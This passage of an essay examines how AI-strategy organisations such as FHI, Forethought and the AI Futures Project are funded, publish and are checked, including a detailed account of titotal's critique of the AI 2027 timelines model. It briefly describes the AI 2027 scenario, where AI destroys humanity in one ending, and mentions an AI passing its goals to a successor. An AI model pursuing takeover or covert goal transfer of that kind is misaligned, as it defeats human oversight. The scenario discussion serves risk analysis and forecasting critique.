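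The university also made it very hard to dismiss anyone, so FHI offered contracts of two or three years and extended only about 30 per cent of them. Each extension was a judgement on the researcher's work, much like an LTFF renewal. But Bostrom had by then watched the researcher for years, while an LTFF manager might have seen two drafts and some references.

### Papers, books and technical reports

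FHI at first published heavily in the usual academic venues, producing 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, and five books between November 2005 and July 2007. It had a director and three salaried researchers at the time, so this was ten journal papers each in under two years, though associates may have written some. According to Sandberg, members felt strong pressure to write recognisably academic papers, sometimes on less relevant topics, to pay the bills and fit in.

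The journalist Tom Ough reports in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that the pressure to publish in traditional ways decreased over time. FHI had its own series of technical reports for work it considered too brief, too technical or too far from mainstream interests for a journal. The institute's *Archived Papers* lists 26 of them from 2008 to 2024, fewer than the journal papers FHI published in its first two years. Some reports later appeared in journals. *Racing to the Precipice*, a mathematical model of rival teams cutting corners on safety to build AI first, came out as a report in 2013 and in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which argued that advanced AI could take the form of many separate services instead of a single agent with goals, stayed a report but was still influential.

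The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) published its work on AI strategy in journals less often than its work on other risks. Of the nine key papers on AI governance listed on its website, three appeared in journals, one at a conference, and five as reports or preprints. At least 11 of its 15 key papers on existential and catastrophic risk appeared in journals. Open Philanthropy's funding may not explain the difference. Seven of the nine governance papers date from after 2017, when that funding had started, but all three risk papers from those years still went to journals or an academic book. The numbers are small and FHI chose the papers itself, but they fit the pattern at AI Impacts and Epoch AI, where the kind of work influenced the venue more than the grant did.

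Books reached the largest audiences. Bostrom began *Superintelligence* (2014) in 2009 as one chapter of a book on existential risk. FHI circulated an early manuscript at a conference in January 2011, and a study group discussed the work in progress and wrote related papers. The book became a bestseller in the year it was published. Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) was also for general readers, and a British prime minister quoted it at the United Nations.

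FHI also helped create one of the main alternatives to journals. In November 2006 it started a group blog, *Overcoming Bias*, from which LessWrong later grew.

Some of the institute's research never reached anyone outside it. *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025) describes a 2019 brainstorming session about what might kill the institute. The suggestions were listed in a Google document, which apparently wasn't shared outside the institute. One was that too much research ended up in private Google documents. Ten colleagues voted for that suggestion, while the most popular one got 15 votes.

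Publication in journals did not settle arguments about the quality of FHI's research. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar at FHI, told Ough that much of it was poor and might even have harmed people's understanding of global risk. Seth Baum, who works at another think tank that studies catastrophic risks, said FHI had backed up its fame with significant research.

### The freeze and the closure

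Open Philanthropy's second grant was more than three times what the Martin School, Amlin and private donors had given in FHI's first decade. The donation was the largest in the history of the philosophy faculty, which housed FHI. The money was unrestricted, and FHI grew to about 40 staff. But it never spent a large part of the grant, because the faculty had few people to handle appointments and then stopped most appointments.

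The faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising in 2020, and the institute could seldom replace researchers who left. Accepting money had also become difficult. FHI staff once counted the emails it took to get a small grant into their account after both the funder and the university had approved it, and there were 308. When Jan Kulveit wanted to expand a project forecasting the spread of COVID-19, a philanthropic funder offered to pay, but the expansion never happened because the paperwork was too much. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

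The quarrel was partly about academic standing. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". But FHI also annoyed its hosts in ways unrelated to publishing. Staff travelled without risk assessments and used Gmail when they should have used Outlook. At FHI's request, Open Philanthropy asked the vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy, which was poorly received. Sandberg admits that he and his colleagues put too little effort into university politics.

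In 2023 Oxford suspended Bostrom while it investigated a racist email he had written in 1996 and had since repudiated. It concluded that he was not a racist and let him return. According to Bostrom, the university later said that it was closing FHI because it lacked the capacity to manage the institute, and that the email had played no part. In its public statement, Oxford said only that it regularly reviews how best to organise its research.

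Ough contrasts FHI with the Global Priorities Institute, another young institute in the same faculty, which did more conventional academic work and outlived FHI. Forethought's *Donate* page now lists the Global Priorities Institute among the groups that no longer exist, so the contrast doesn't show that more journal papers would have saved FHI.

### Forethought's money and readers

Forethought started in mid-2024, a few months after FHI closed, and launched publicly in March 2025. Davidson founded it with Amrit Sidhu-Brar, Max Dalton, who directs it, and William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism. They built it out of an older charity, the Forethought Foundation, and kept some of its legal and administrative arrangements. The old foundation had a more academic purpose. Open Philanthropy's *Forethought Foundation Global Priorities Research* records a grant of £278,488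 to help it promote academic research.

Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) gives two budgets for 2026. The baseline of $4.1 million would pay for about 13 full-time-equivalent staff, and the expansion budget of $5.1 million for about 16. Both come to a little under $320,000 a person, including programmes and overheads. The baseline is nearly 100 times the average LTFF grant. In October 2026 Forethought's website listed 13 staff.

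Forethought can set its own salaries because it is not bound by a university pay scale. In its *(Senior) Research Fellow* advertisement from autumn 2025, it offered senior researchers in Britain £130,000 to £150,000, with more for exceptional candidates. It asked them for a strong record of original research but did not require a doctorate or journal papers.

Forethought's money first came from two wealthy donors, and a reader of the launch announcement asked why it had not named them. By late 2025 it had more supporters. *Research on how to navigate the transition*, Forethought's appeal on the funding website Manifund, reports that it raised $5.2 million in 12 months from private donors and institutions. Neither the appeal nor Forethought's *About us* page lists them, so readers cannot check whether any large donor has a stake in the AI companies whose staff Forethought advises.

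Coefficient Giving evaluated Forethought and recommends it to other donors, but Coefficient Giving's own main backers do not fund it. In *Forethought has room for more funding*, Dalton explained that their foundation, Good Ventures, did not consider Forethought a good fit for its preferences at the time, though he could not speak for its reasons. He was asking for fairly unrestricted money and warned donors that the research topics might change.

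One donor on Manifund was Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher with a budget to distribute there. He wrote that he had not engaged much with Forethought's work and was relying on people he respected and on favourable opinions from Open Philanthropy and Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors. Tegan McCaslin had received her first LTFF grant for similar reasons, but that was $30,000 for one person, while Forethought was raising millions.

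Forethought says it shares its results with AI think tanks, companies, policy-makers who focus on transformative AI, and the general public. When it launched, it expected to write mostly for specialists inside those organisations and to leave direct work with policy-makers to others. Forethought does not name university researchers in either description of its audience.

### A paper from seminar to podcast

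Forethought's researchers comment on one another's drafts and ask outside researchers for feedback. A new research fellow, commenting on *A personal take on why you should work at Forethought maybe*, described colleagues as kind but unafraid to disagree openly. Many academics also get feedback on a paper before they submit it, but a journal can still reject it. Forethought, by contrast, promised its senior researchers that they could publish freely. It releases finished work through its website, podcast and newsletter, and offers help with academic or book publishing to staff who want it.

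*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Moorhouse, came out on launch day, 11 March 2025. It argues that AI could compress a century of progress into a decade and create many dangers besides AI escaping human control. Forethought's founders had been working through such ideas in Google documents and a series of seminars. They put the paper on their website and linked to it from the EA Forum, where it received 15 comments.

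MacAskill then discussed the argument on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity he co-founded. The episode was the podcast's most popular up to that time, and the YouTube version had 140,000 views by late 2025. 80,000 Hours also told Forethought that its research was one of the main influences on a new ranking of the world's most pressing problems.

Forethought mentions no journal submissions in its appeals to donors. If *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* took as long as *Racing to the Precipice* to go from report to journal, the journal version would appear in 2028.

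The paper's main claim depends partly on how quickly AI could improve itself. Forethought examined this two weeks later in a second paper, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* A key number is the return on research, meaning how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If AI does all the research, and doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run, then each doubling of efficiency comes faster than the last when the return is above 1 and slower when it is below 1.

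In 2026 a reader called Serhat, commenting on the Forethought appeal, pointed out that estimates of this number for computer vision ran from 0.8 to 2.4. If the first doubling takes a year, the next two take about eight and five months with a return of 2.4, but about 14 and 17 months with a return of 0.8, in which case there is no explosion. Serhat also objected that the paper measured research effort by the number of researchers and extended past trends into a very different future.

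A journal reviewer could well have raised the same points, but Serhat raised them more than a year after the paper came out, on a fundraising site that few of the paper's readers would visit.

### Showing donors results

Forethought tells donors that it published more than 20 papers in its first year and that people have viewed its research over 100,000 times. It puts more emphasis on who has used the work. Besides 80,000 Hours, it cites AI companies that it advises and Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, who it says created a venture capital fund because of its research. Its staff also contributed to the International AI Safety Report, which governments from around the world support.

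Forethought's page for donors also includes testimonials, mostly from people in the same small field. Joe Carlsmith had been Davidson's colleague at Open Philanthropy. Zach Freitas-Groff, who won a prize in Open Philanthropy's 2023 essay contest, works at Longview, which recommends Forethought to donors. Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster, wrote that he would probably want to work at Forethought if he did not have his own project. They know the subject and may well be right, but their testimonials do not give donors an independent opinion.

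A comment under the Manifund appeal from Ethan Perez, an AI safety researcher, is more useful evidence. He wrote that Forethought's papers had raised several research areas that he and some of his collaborators had not considered or prioritised. If he named the projects, outsiders could check what changed.

Serhat asked which verifiable results would show that the research was working, and which findings would persuade Forethought that much of it was wrong. He argued that publications and podcast views do not show that anyone has reduced a risk. Dalton had conceded part of this in *Forethought has room for more funding*, where he called Forethought a "high variance bet" and said it was unclear how to calculate its value even roughly.

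### How much of the difference comes from the university

Forethought has had more freedom than FHI to hire, raise money and release work quickly. It is less clear how much of the difference in publishing comes from leaving Oxford, partly because the overlap in people has shrunk. Neither Ord nor Moorhouse was among Forethought's 13 staff in October 2026. The people who joined Forethought had also chosen to work outside a university, so they may already have cared less about journals.

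FHI had to persuade other academics that its subject was respectable. When AI researchers doubted there was any real science in AI safety, FHI's members responded partly by publishing at AI conferences. By 2025 governments and AI companies employed people who already wanted this kind of research, and Forethought could write for them directly. FHI's own publishing had become less academic as it gained funding and influence, although it stayed in the same faculty.

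The speed of AI progress has also made delays more harmful. Three years between a report and a journal article did little harm in 2013, but Forethought now lists being too slow to affect the development of AGI among its most likely causes of failure. Bostrom, who spent five years on *Superintelligence*, told Ough that shorter projects suit the present better, and he would probably think so wherever he worked.

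The Centre for the Governance of AI would make a fairer comparison. It was FHI's largest team until 2021, when it left Oxford to escape the faculty's restrictions and became an independent organisation working on the same subject. That year its researchers co-wrote an article for *Nature Machine Intelligence*, and the centre released a report on the failed 1946 attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control. Both are on FHI's list of key papers.

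## The AI Futures Project and AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit, after leaving OpenAI in mid-2024. The project is the reason he does not want to work at Forethought. In August 2021 he had published a blog post, "What 2026 Looks Like", which described the next five years of AI year by year, and OpenAI hired him a year later. He had promised a sequel about 2027 and beyond, but according to *Introducing AI 2027*, on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, he could not speculate freely in public while he worked for the company. In the EA Forum post *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo says instead that he "chickened out". The sequel, also called AI 2027, came out in April 2025 and became one of the most widely read pieces of AI strategy writing funded by philanthropy.

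### A bet on the team

The SFF made its 2024 recommendation of $505,000 before AI 2027 appeared. Alexander, who wrote the text of the scenario, was one of the SFF's recommenders that year. The SFF publishes its figures by track, so they don't show whether he supported the grant.

In spring 2025, after finishing the scenario, the team asked for more funding on Manifund. It needed $1.9 million to keep going until the end of 2026 with no new hires, or $4.7 million with five. In its appeal, *AI Futures Project*, the team told donors that "funding us is a bet on our team" and on broad types of work rather than specific activities.

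The team listed possible activities and estimated the probability that each would become a priority in the second half of 2025. It gave a 50 to 75 per cent chance each to tabletop exercises, a new ending to the scenario with a policy playbook for the US government, frequent blog posts, and meetings with policy-makers and journalists. It gave a 25 to 50 per cent chance each to further endings, better forecasts, and "an activity not listed here". Donors could not demand any of these activities, but they could later check the team's predictions against its work.

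In September 2025 the team announced $1.44 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and $3.05 million from private donors, and said that the SFF would match the next $500,000 in donations. The SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $2,035,000 for general support, which includes the $500,000 match and a $95,000 advance made before the round ended. The remainder is the $1.44 million that the team announced.

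This was the largest recommendation on the SFF's list and four times the previous year's. Three-quarters of it came from the six recommenders in the Main track, and again none came from the Fairness track. The match was a new kind of SFF award, paid only if other people also donate. Applicants who agreed to take some of their money this way got a boost in the evaluation. The private donors, who supplied about two-thirds of the $4.49 million in hand, remain unnamed.

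Neel Nanda, who also gave to Forethought, made a token donation and called it a bet on the team's future judgement. He had engaged closely with the team's work, which he had not done with Forethought's. He thought AI 2027's dates were too early but found the story "scarily plausible". He would have been more optimistic about its effect on policy if the team had hired someone with lobbying experience. Austin Chen, who approved the appeal for Manifund, was unimpressed by an early version of AI 2027 but thought the published one was much better. Both men were funding people who had just shown what they could do, which is less risky than funding beginners, as the LTFF did.

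### A dated story with technical supplements

AI 2027 follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, from 2025 to the end of 2027. OpenBrain focuses on AI that can speed up AI research, and its models improve until they can do all the company's coding and then all its research. A Chinese rival races to catch up. By late 2027, AI is far more capable than people, and the story splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the company presses on and AI destroys humanity, while in the "slowdown" ending, people keep control.

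Five technical supplements to AI 2027 cover when AI will be able to automate coding, how fast progress will go after that, how much computing power companies will have, what goals the AI systems will develop, and how well companies can protect their models from theft. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) describes AI 2027 as essentially well-researched science fiction. It contrasts it with the long manifestos that others in the industry had written, such as "Situational Awareness" by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher.

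The donation page *AI Futures Project* lists policy-makers, AI companies, entrepreneurs, safety researchers and the general public as the people the team hopes to help. A story with supplements comes close to serving them all. Officials can read it as the script of a war game. Governments already use war games to prepare for conflicts nobody can predict in detail, and the team itself compares the story to war games about Taiwan. Company researchers can check the story against what they know of their own laboratories. Nanda said it had made him think about whether an AI would try to pass on its own goals to its successor. The public can simply read the story, and one donor on Manifund had used it to discuss AI with friends and family.

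The tabletop exercises turn the scenario into a game of about four hours for 8 to 14 people. Each player takes a role, such as the US president or the head of a leading AI company, and tries to act as that person would. An official who plays may have to decide whether to shut down a data centre, which reading a journal article would not require.

The dated format had a drawback, however, because the forecast behind it changed before publication. When the team began writing, 2027 was Kokotajlo's median for AGI, the year by which he saw a 50 per cent chance of it. By the time of publication his median was 2028, and 2027 was only the single most likely year. The team said so in the first footnote, but far more people saw the title. Kokotajlo later gave the understandable reason that moving every event back a year would have taken a lot of work without changing the lessons.

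Readers also disagreed about what the supplements were for. Some assumed the team had built its models first and then written a story from the results. Habryka, who helped with the website, thought the timelines supplement was more like a rough check that the story wasn't absurd. According to Kokotajlo, the team took its computing figures directly from a supplement but developed the story and the timelines model side by side.

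### Visitors, exercises and changed decisions

The team told donors that AI 2027 had drawn about a million visitors to its website and that the team had run about 35 tabletop exercises, demand for which had spread only by word of mouth. Within weeks, 166,000 people had watched a podcast interview about the scenario, and team members had given talks at Harvard and OpenAI. Interest continued into 2026. In July, Semafor's *View* recalled that the scenario had attracted attention in both technology and politics, and on 30 September Kokotajlo testified to a US Senate subcommittee, according to the AI Futures Project's blog.

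These figures measure attention. Anyone who left after the first paragraph counts as a visitor, and a senator may hear a witness without changing their vote. The appeal's only evidence about decisions is that two people said the exercise had led them to change their career path. At 8 to 14 players each, 35 exercises would have had between 280 and 490 places. More players may have changed their plans without telling anyone, but the team did not report a systematic survey. The appeal also did not identify any law, budget or company policy that had changed because of AI 2027.

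The influence of an exercise is hard to trace, since an official who later reacts better in a crisis may not remember why. The team could still ask players before and after the exercise what they would do in a few specific situations, which would give it a result to show donors without relying on volunteers to come forward.

### How good was the 2021 forecast?

Kokotajlo's reputation as a forecaster is based largely on "What 2026 Looks Like". Alexander thought that anyone who didn't notice its date could mistake it for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the four years that followed.

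The appeal to donors lists the main predictions that Kokotajlo got right. He predicted that companies would fine-tune language models as chatbots, that training a model would cost over $100 million, and that models would reason by writing out intermediate steps. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, and OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024. These were good predictions to make in August 2021, when hardly anyone outside the field had talked to a language model.

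The list leaves out the predictions Kokotajlo got wrong. He expected AI to match human experts at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in 2025, but Meta's Cicero was already beating most of its opponents in an online league in 2022. He also expected chatbot growth to slow in 2024 because most people who wanted a chatbot would already have one, but ChatGPT's weekly users roughly tripled that year. In both cases AI moved faster than he had predicted.

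One good forecast is limited evidence of skill, because many people were guessing about AI in 2021 and readers remember the one who did well. AI 2027 is a fairer test because critics started checking it as soon as it came out.

### titotal's critique of the timelines model

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) was the most thorough early check of the scenario. Titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist who works outside AI, writes that they had meant to ignore AI 2027 and wait for it to fail, but people kept sharing it. Titotal read the code behind the timelines supplement in their spare time and published the critique in June 2025 on a newsletter, LessWrong and the EA Forum. Eli Lifland, the AI Futures Project researcher mainly responsible for the model, checked a draft for factual errors.

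The model estimates when a leading company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do all the coding that the company's best engineers do, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two versions uses time horizons, a measure developed by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. An AI has an 80 per cent time horizon of one hour if it succeeds at 80 per cent of tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Each forecaster chose the horizon at which an AI would count as a superhuman coder, and Lifland chose ten years.

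The model started in 2025 with a horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. In one version of the curve, to which the forecasters gave about 40 to 45 per cent of the weight, every doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, the second about 4.1 and the third about 3.6. The time needed for *n* doublings is therefore

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

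As *n* grows, 0.9ⁿ approaches zero, so the total can never exceed 45 months. The curve therefore reaches an infinite time horizon after 45 months, whatever the starting point.

For example, if a working year has 2,000 hours, going from 15 minutes to Lifland's threshold of ten years takes about 16 doublings, which the curve completes in about 37 months. If the best AI of 2025 could manage only tasks of 15 nanoseconds, 60 billion times shorter, it would need about 52 doublings, but the curve would complete them in just under 45 months, only eight months later. With a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, the same change in starting point would delay reaching the threshold by more than 13 years.

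A Reddit user had run the team's simulation with the ability of today's AI set at 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035 because more than half of the simulations used other curves. In the simulations that use this curve, at least, the forecast hardly depends on how good today's AI is, which is a serious problem. The team also allowed for no uncertainty in the 10 per cent figure, on which the 45 months depend.

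titotal did not claim that progress must be slower. They fitted two curves to METR's data almost equally well, and one reached infinity by 2030 while the other reached a horizon of a few months. Their point was that 11 measurements could not show which was right.

titotal found other faults. Run backwards, the model implied that AI was already making research 66 per cent faster than in 2022, while one of the forecasters had put the figure at 3 to 30 per cent. The supplement described fitting a curve to results from a test of AI research skills, but the simulation used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves. A graph that Alexander and Kokotajlo had shared as the scenario's prediction did not come from the model. titotal also wrongly accused the team of leaving a number out of its write-up when it was in a table, then corrected the error and apologised.

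Peer review might have caught some of this, because a journal reviewer would have known that checking the mathematics was part of the job. The team said that hundreds of people had reviewed AI 2027 before publication, far more than a journal would arrange, and that they included Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known AI researchers. But Lifland later said that almost none of them had looked at the timelines write-up, and that nobody had raised titotal's objections. The team had put about 5 per cent as much effort into the timelines model as into the story.

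### The reply, the bounty and the revisions

Lifland first replied in a comment on behalf of himself and Kokotajlo. He admitted several mistakes, including the misleading graph, but thought the model was still the best available and challenged others to improve on it. He also apologised for updating the forecast on the website without announcing it. The new version had gone up on 8 June, after titotal had written most of the critique. It put the median date for a superhuman coder at 2029 or 2030, depending on the method, but still gave a roughly 25 to 40 per cent chance of one by the end of 2027.

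Changing the numbers in the AI 2027 supplement in a way that returning readers could miss was a bad way to correct a forecast that a million people had come to see. A journal would have kept the original article and published a dated correction beside it. An archived copy of the supplement let titotal compare the two versions.

The team's full reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, followed in December 2025. Fixing the faults found by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few smaller ones moved Lifland's median in the time-horizon model from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to about 30 per cent. Correcting one error titotal had found in the calculation of how much AI speeds up research accounted for nine months of the delay. Lifland had written in his first comment that the criticisms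 would not move the team's overall median much, but he later added that they might.

The team defended the infinite curve. It conceded that its original reasoning had been underdeveloped, but now thought that accelerating growth deserved more than the 45 per cent weight it had given it. It argued that an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has, by definition, an infinite time horizon, which only an accelerating curve can reach in finite time. It also argued that long tasks have more in common with one another than short ones do, so an AI that can plan, notice its mistakes and recover from them over a thousand years of work has most of what it needs for two thousand. titotal had already called the idea of an infinite horizon unreasonable, and doubted that long tasks would be easier for AI systems that learn from examples, because there are fewer examples of long projects.

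The argument was still going in August 2026, when the podcast AXRP devoted episode 50 (2026) to AI 2027 and discussed, among other topics, when time horizons become infinite. The same month, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that forecasting from time horizons had "huge weaknesses", because nobody knew what horizon would be enough to automate coding and because different views about accelerating growth led to vastly different dates. titotal had identified both problems 14 months earlier. The three forecasters now preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers.

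The team paid titotal and Johnson $500 each under a programme that rewarded people for finding errors. Journals almost never pay for corrections, and by paying, the team also publicly admitted that each critic was right about something. The payment was small for the work involved, since titotal's article was nearly as long as the write-up it criticised. Titotal said they were motivated by the scenario's spread, so a less famous forecast with the same bounty might have attracted no critics. The team also held a contest for rival scenarios, and titotal wrote one but said it was not a forecast.

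Betting also holds forecasters to account, because they lose money when they are wrong. It works poorly for the main claim here, because someone who correctly bet that superintelligence would end the world could not use the winnings. The useful bets are therefore about earlier milestones, such as test scores or company revenues.

In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought the episode showed public review working as it should, because the team had posted a wrong answer at length, received a careful correction and improved its model. He was also one of three recommenders in the SFF's 2025 Freedom track, which contributed $361,000 to the project. His description is fair, but the correction came two months after the launch, when most of the million visitors had already visited the site.

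### Grading AI 2027 against events

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that the quantities they could measure had moved at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

| Item | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software | 85% | 74.5% |
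| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top US company over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The total depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo first averaged within categories such as computing power and revenue, so that seven similar predictions about computing would not dominate the other eight. Their figure is less flattering than the plain average of all 15 predictions, which is 75 per cent, or the median, which is 84 per cent. They published a spreadsheet with every prediction, so readers can average them differently.

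METR's time horizons had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the original model that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, as in the story. They had grown at only 0.66 times the pace in the misleading graph that the team had shared publicly in 2025, but that comparison tests the graph rather than the model.

The authors' changing estimates also complicate the grading. One of the worst results was for uplift, the extra speed that AI gives to software research. A reply defending the calculation, posted under an outside assessment on Second Thoughts, said the figure was low mainly because the team had changed its estimate of uplift, not because uplift had grown so slowly. If the authors lower the starting point after making the forecast, progress since then will look slower than it was.

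The team's timelines lengthened during 2025 and then shortened. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median forecast for when an AI could replace a company's programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. They gave four reasons, including faster growth in time horizons and how impressive they found a new Anthropic model. These dated posts are a big improvement on the unannounced update of June 2025, because anyone can see what changed and when.

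The largest revision came on 10 November 2026. Five days earlier METR had estimated, after 11 weeks inside Anthropic, that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and that AI caused roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast, a speedup that came five months earlier than in the AI 2027 scenario. All the team's forecasters now expected that an AI able to replace a company's entire research staff would arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. In August even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest, had given a 50 per cent chance of this before 2029.

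The acceleration supported the 2025 scenario but counted against the team's current model. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of that model had put the probability of such a large speed-up by November below 4 per cent. Lifland and colleagues acknowledged this and looked for the cause, but reached no firm conclusion.

Outside the project, Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the revision in *Quickly, There's No Time*, but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) noted that many premises of such forecasts remain disputed, and that Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence in METR's report. Outsiders therefore could not check the figure that had most influenced the forecasts.

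Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared AI 2027 with AI's performance in companies' actual work. The scenario's chart showed that by late 2026 AI would complete tasks that take people months, with 80 per cent success. Data from inside OpenAI and Google put the task length at about 16 and 9 minutes respectively. Naam concluded that the scenario overestimated AI's performance on real tasks by a factor of more than 100. The chart used METR's tests, and its authors had warned that real work would be harder, but METR estimated the gap at tenfold at most.

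Naam and METR may both be right about the present, because a researcher who hands AI dozens of ten-minute tasks a day can work much faster even if the AI cannot finish a month's project alone. They disagree more about the future. Naam found that the length of real tasks at OpenAI had grown much more slowly from June to October than AI 2027 implied. If that continues, AI looks unlikely to replace whole research teams in 2027. The AI Futures Project, however, expects AI to keep speeding up the research that improves it.

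### AI 2040 and an estimate made in a day

The policy playbook that donors had heard about in 2025 grew into a second scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which six authors published on 9 July 2026. It describes the future the team wants, whereas AI 2027 described one the team feared. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, companies make all AI research public, and dozens of firms worldwide are allowed to catch up with the leaders. Each country deters the other from cheating by being able to destroy its computing power, much as nuclear powers deter each other with the threat of retaliation.

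The team shared the plan first with Axios, whose *First look* (2026) presented it as a call to slow the race so that the world has time to prepare. Semafor's columnist pointed out that the plan still allows enough AI for very fast economic growth, but thought it read a bit like a fairy tale because world leaders put aside politics and greed. Kokotajlo replied that the aim was careful analysis, not persuasion, and that he hoped people with more political skill would make it compelling. Given that aim, it is fair to expect less persuasion from the plan itself, although a proposal to two governments must eventually persuade someone. The day after the launch, his colleague Thomas Larsen published a list of remaining work.

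By the end of the year, the team was applying its models to companies' decisions as they were announced. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on slowing AI development. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the main passage on LessWrong the same day in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei called this "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart.

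The AI Futures Project responded on 1 December with *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). Lifland estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research would continue in the meantime. Lifland compared the delay with waiting periods, during which a company may not use a new model to develop more capable ones.

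| Measure | Delay to an AI that can replace all AI researchers | Delay to an AI that can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

The figures are medians and assume that the company applies the waiting period throughout. Amodei had promised to try the 14-day version and suggested the longer one for legislation. Lifland supported both but thought even 60 to 90 days was too short. The comparison is useful to anyone drafting such a law because it shows that a rule about how companies use new models could matter much more than a pause in training.

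Nobody outside the team could have reviewed the calculation properly in a day, and the model behind it had not predicted the acceleration at Anthropic three weeks earlier. Lifland said the waiting periods were very uncertain and that two to three days was probably a slight underestimate. The ranking of the measures is easier to believe than the exact numbers because it follows from whether AI research continues during the delay. A peer-reviewed version could hardly have appeared before January 2027, when Anthropic planned to start training.

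## Newsletters paid for by readers, patrons and foundations

Some newsletter writers work about as fast as the AI Futures Project did when it assessed Anthropic's training delay within a day. Anonymous donors pay Zvi Mowshowitz to write full time, and he publishes about five posts a week in his newsletter, Don't Worry About the Vase. Transformer, which covers the politics of AI, gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, while Timothy B. Lee's Understanding AI depends mainly on subscriptions. None of these writers has time for peer review, so it matters more who funds them and what the funders expect.

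### Zvi Mowshowitz's anonymous donors

Mowshowitz writes for people who want to keep up with AI every week and don't mind skipping parts of very long posts. Everything is free, but he says paid subscriptions motivate him and might help him hire an assistant. The newsletter directory Reletter puts the number of paying subscribers to his newsletter, *Don't Worry About the Vase*, in the hundreds. Even 999 people paying $79 a year, the price of Understanding AI, would bring in less than $80,000.

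Mowshowitz (2025) wrote in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that his blog exists because donors gave him "generous, essentially unconditional, anonymous support" to be a public intellectual and do whatever he thinks best. He says that they give him their opinions but never try to influence his decisions, and that he feels no pressure to justify his work to secure future funding. He recommends the same arrangement for other writers because he thinks repeatedly applying for money distracts people and distorts what they do.

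A LessWrong writer without secure funding described in *the tension between job, career, and the actual work* how distracting it was to spend a lot of time wondering what future patrons might want to fund. The patrons the writer had in mind were recently Anthropic employees. Before that, Open Philanthropy was perhaps the most important, although it had never funded the writer's work.

*Notes on Patronage*, whose author's biggest patron was an effective altruist fund, argues that established writers can often get private money that outsiders never hear about. Its examples are Mowshowitz and Scott Alexander. Alexander has received unsolicited gifts from rich patrons as well as income from subscribers. If private funding like this is common, the public grant lists leave out some of the best-known writers' funding.

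Mowshowitz's readers cannot tell whether any of his donors works for, or has invested in, a company he covers, and they have only his word that the donors don't interfere. Donors can have good reasons to stay anonymous, since people known to give money away get many requests for it. Mowshowitz also works as a consultant for $1,000 an hour, or half that for some non-commercial projects, and clients can pay him to write a post. On the page where he lists these terms, he names no clients and doesn't say whether he would label a commissioned post.

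A bad week has almost no effect on Mowshowitz's income, and even a serious error would mainly hurt his reputation. He admits that he can't fully check every fact, because he publishes quickly and keeps everything free. He asks readers to report errors in the comments and then corrects the online version. If an error matters to the person he wrote about, he may also include a correction in a later post. Otherwise, people who read only the emails may never learn of the correction.

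### A newsletter writer who recommends grants

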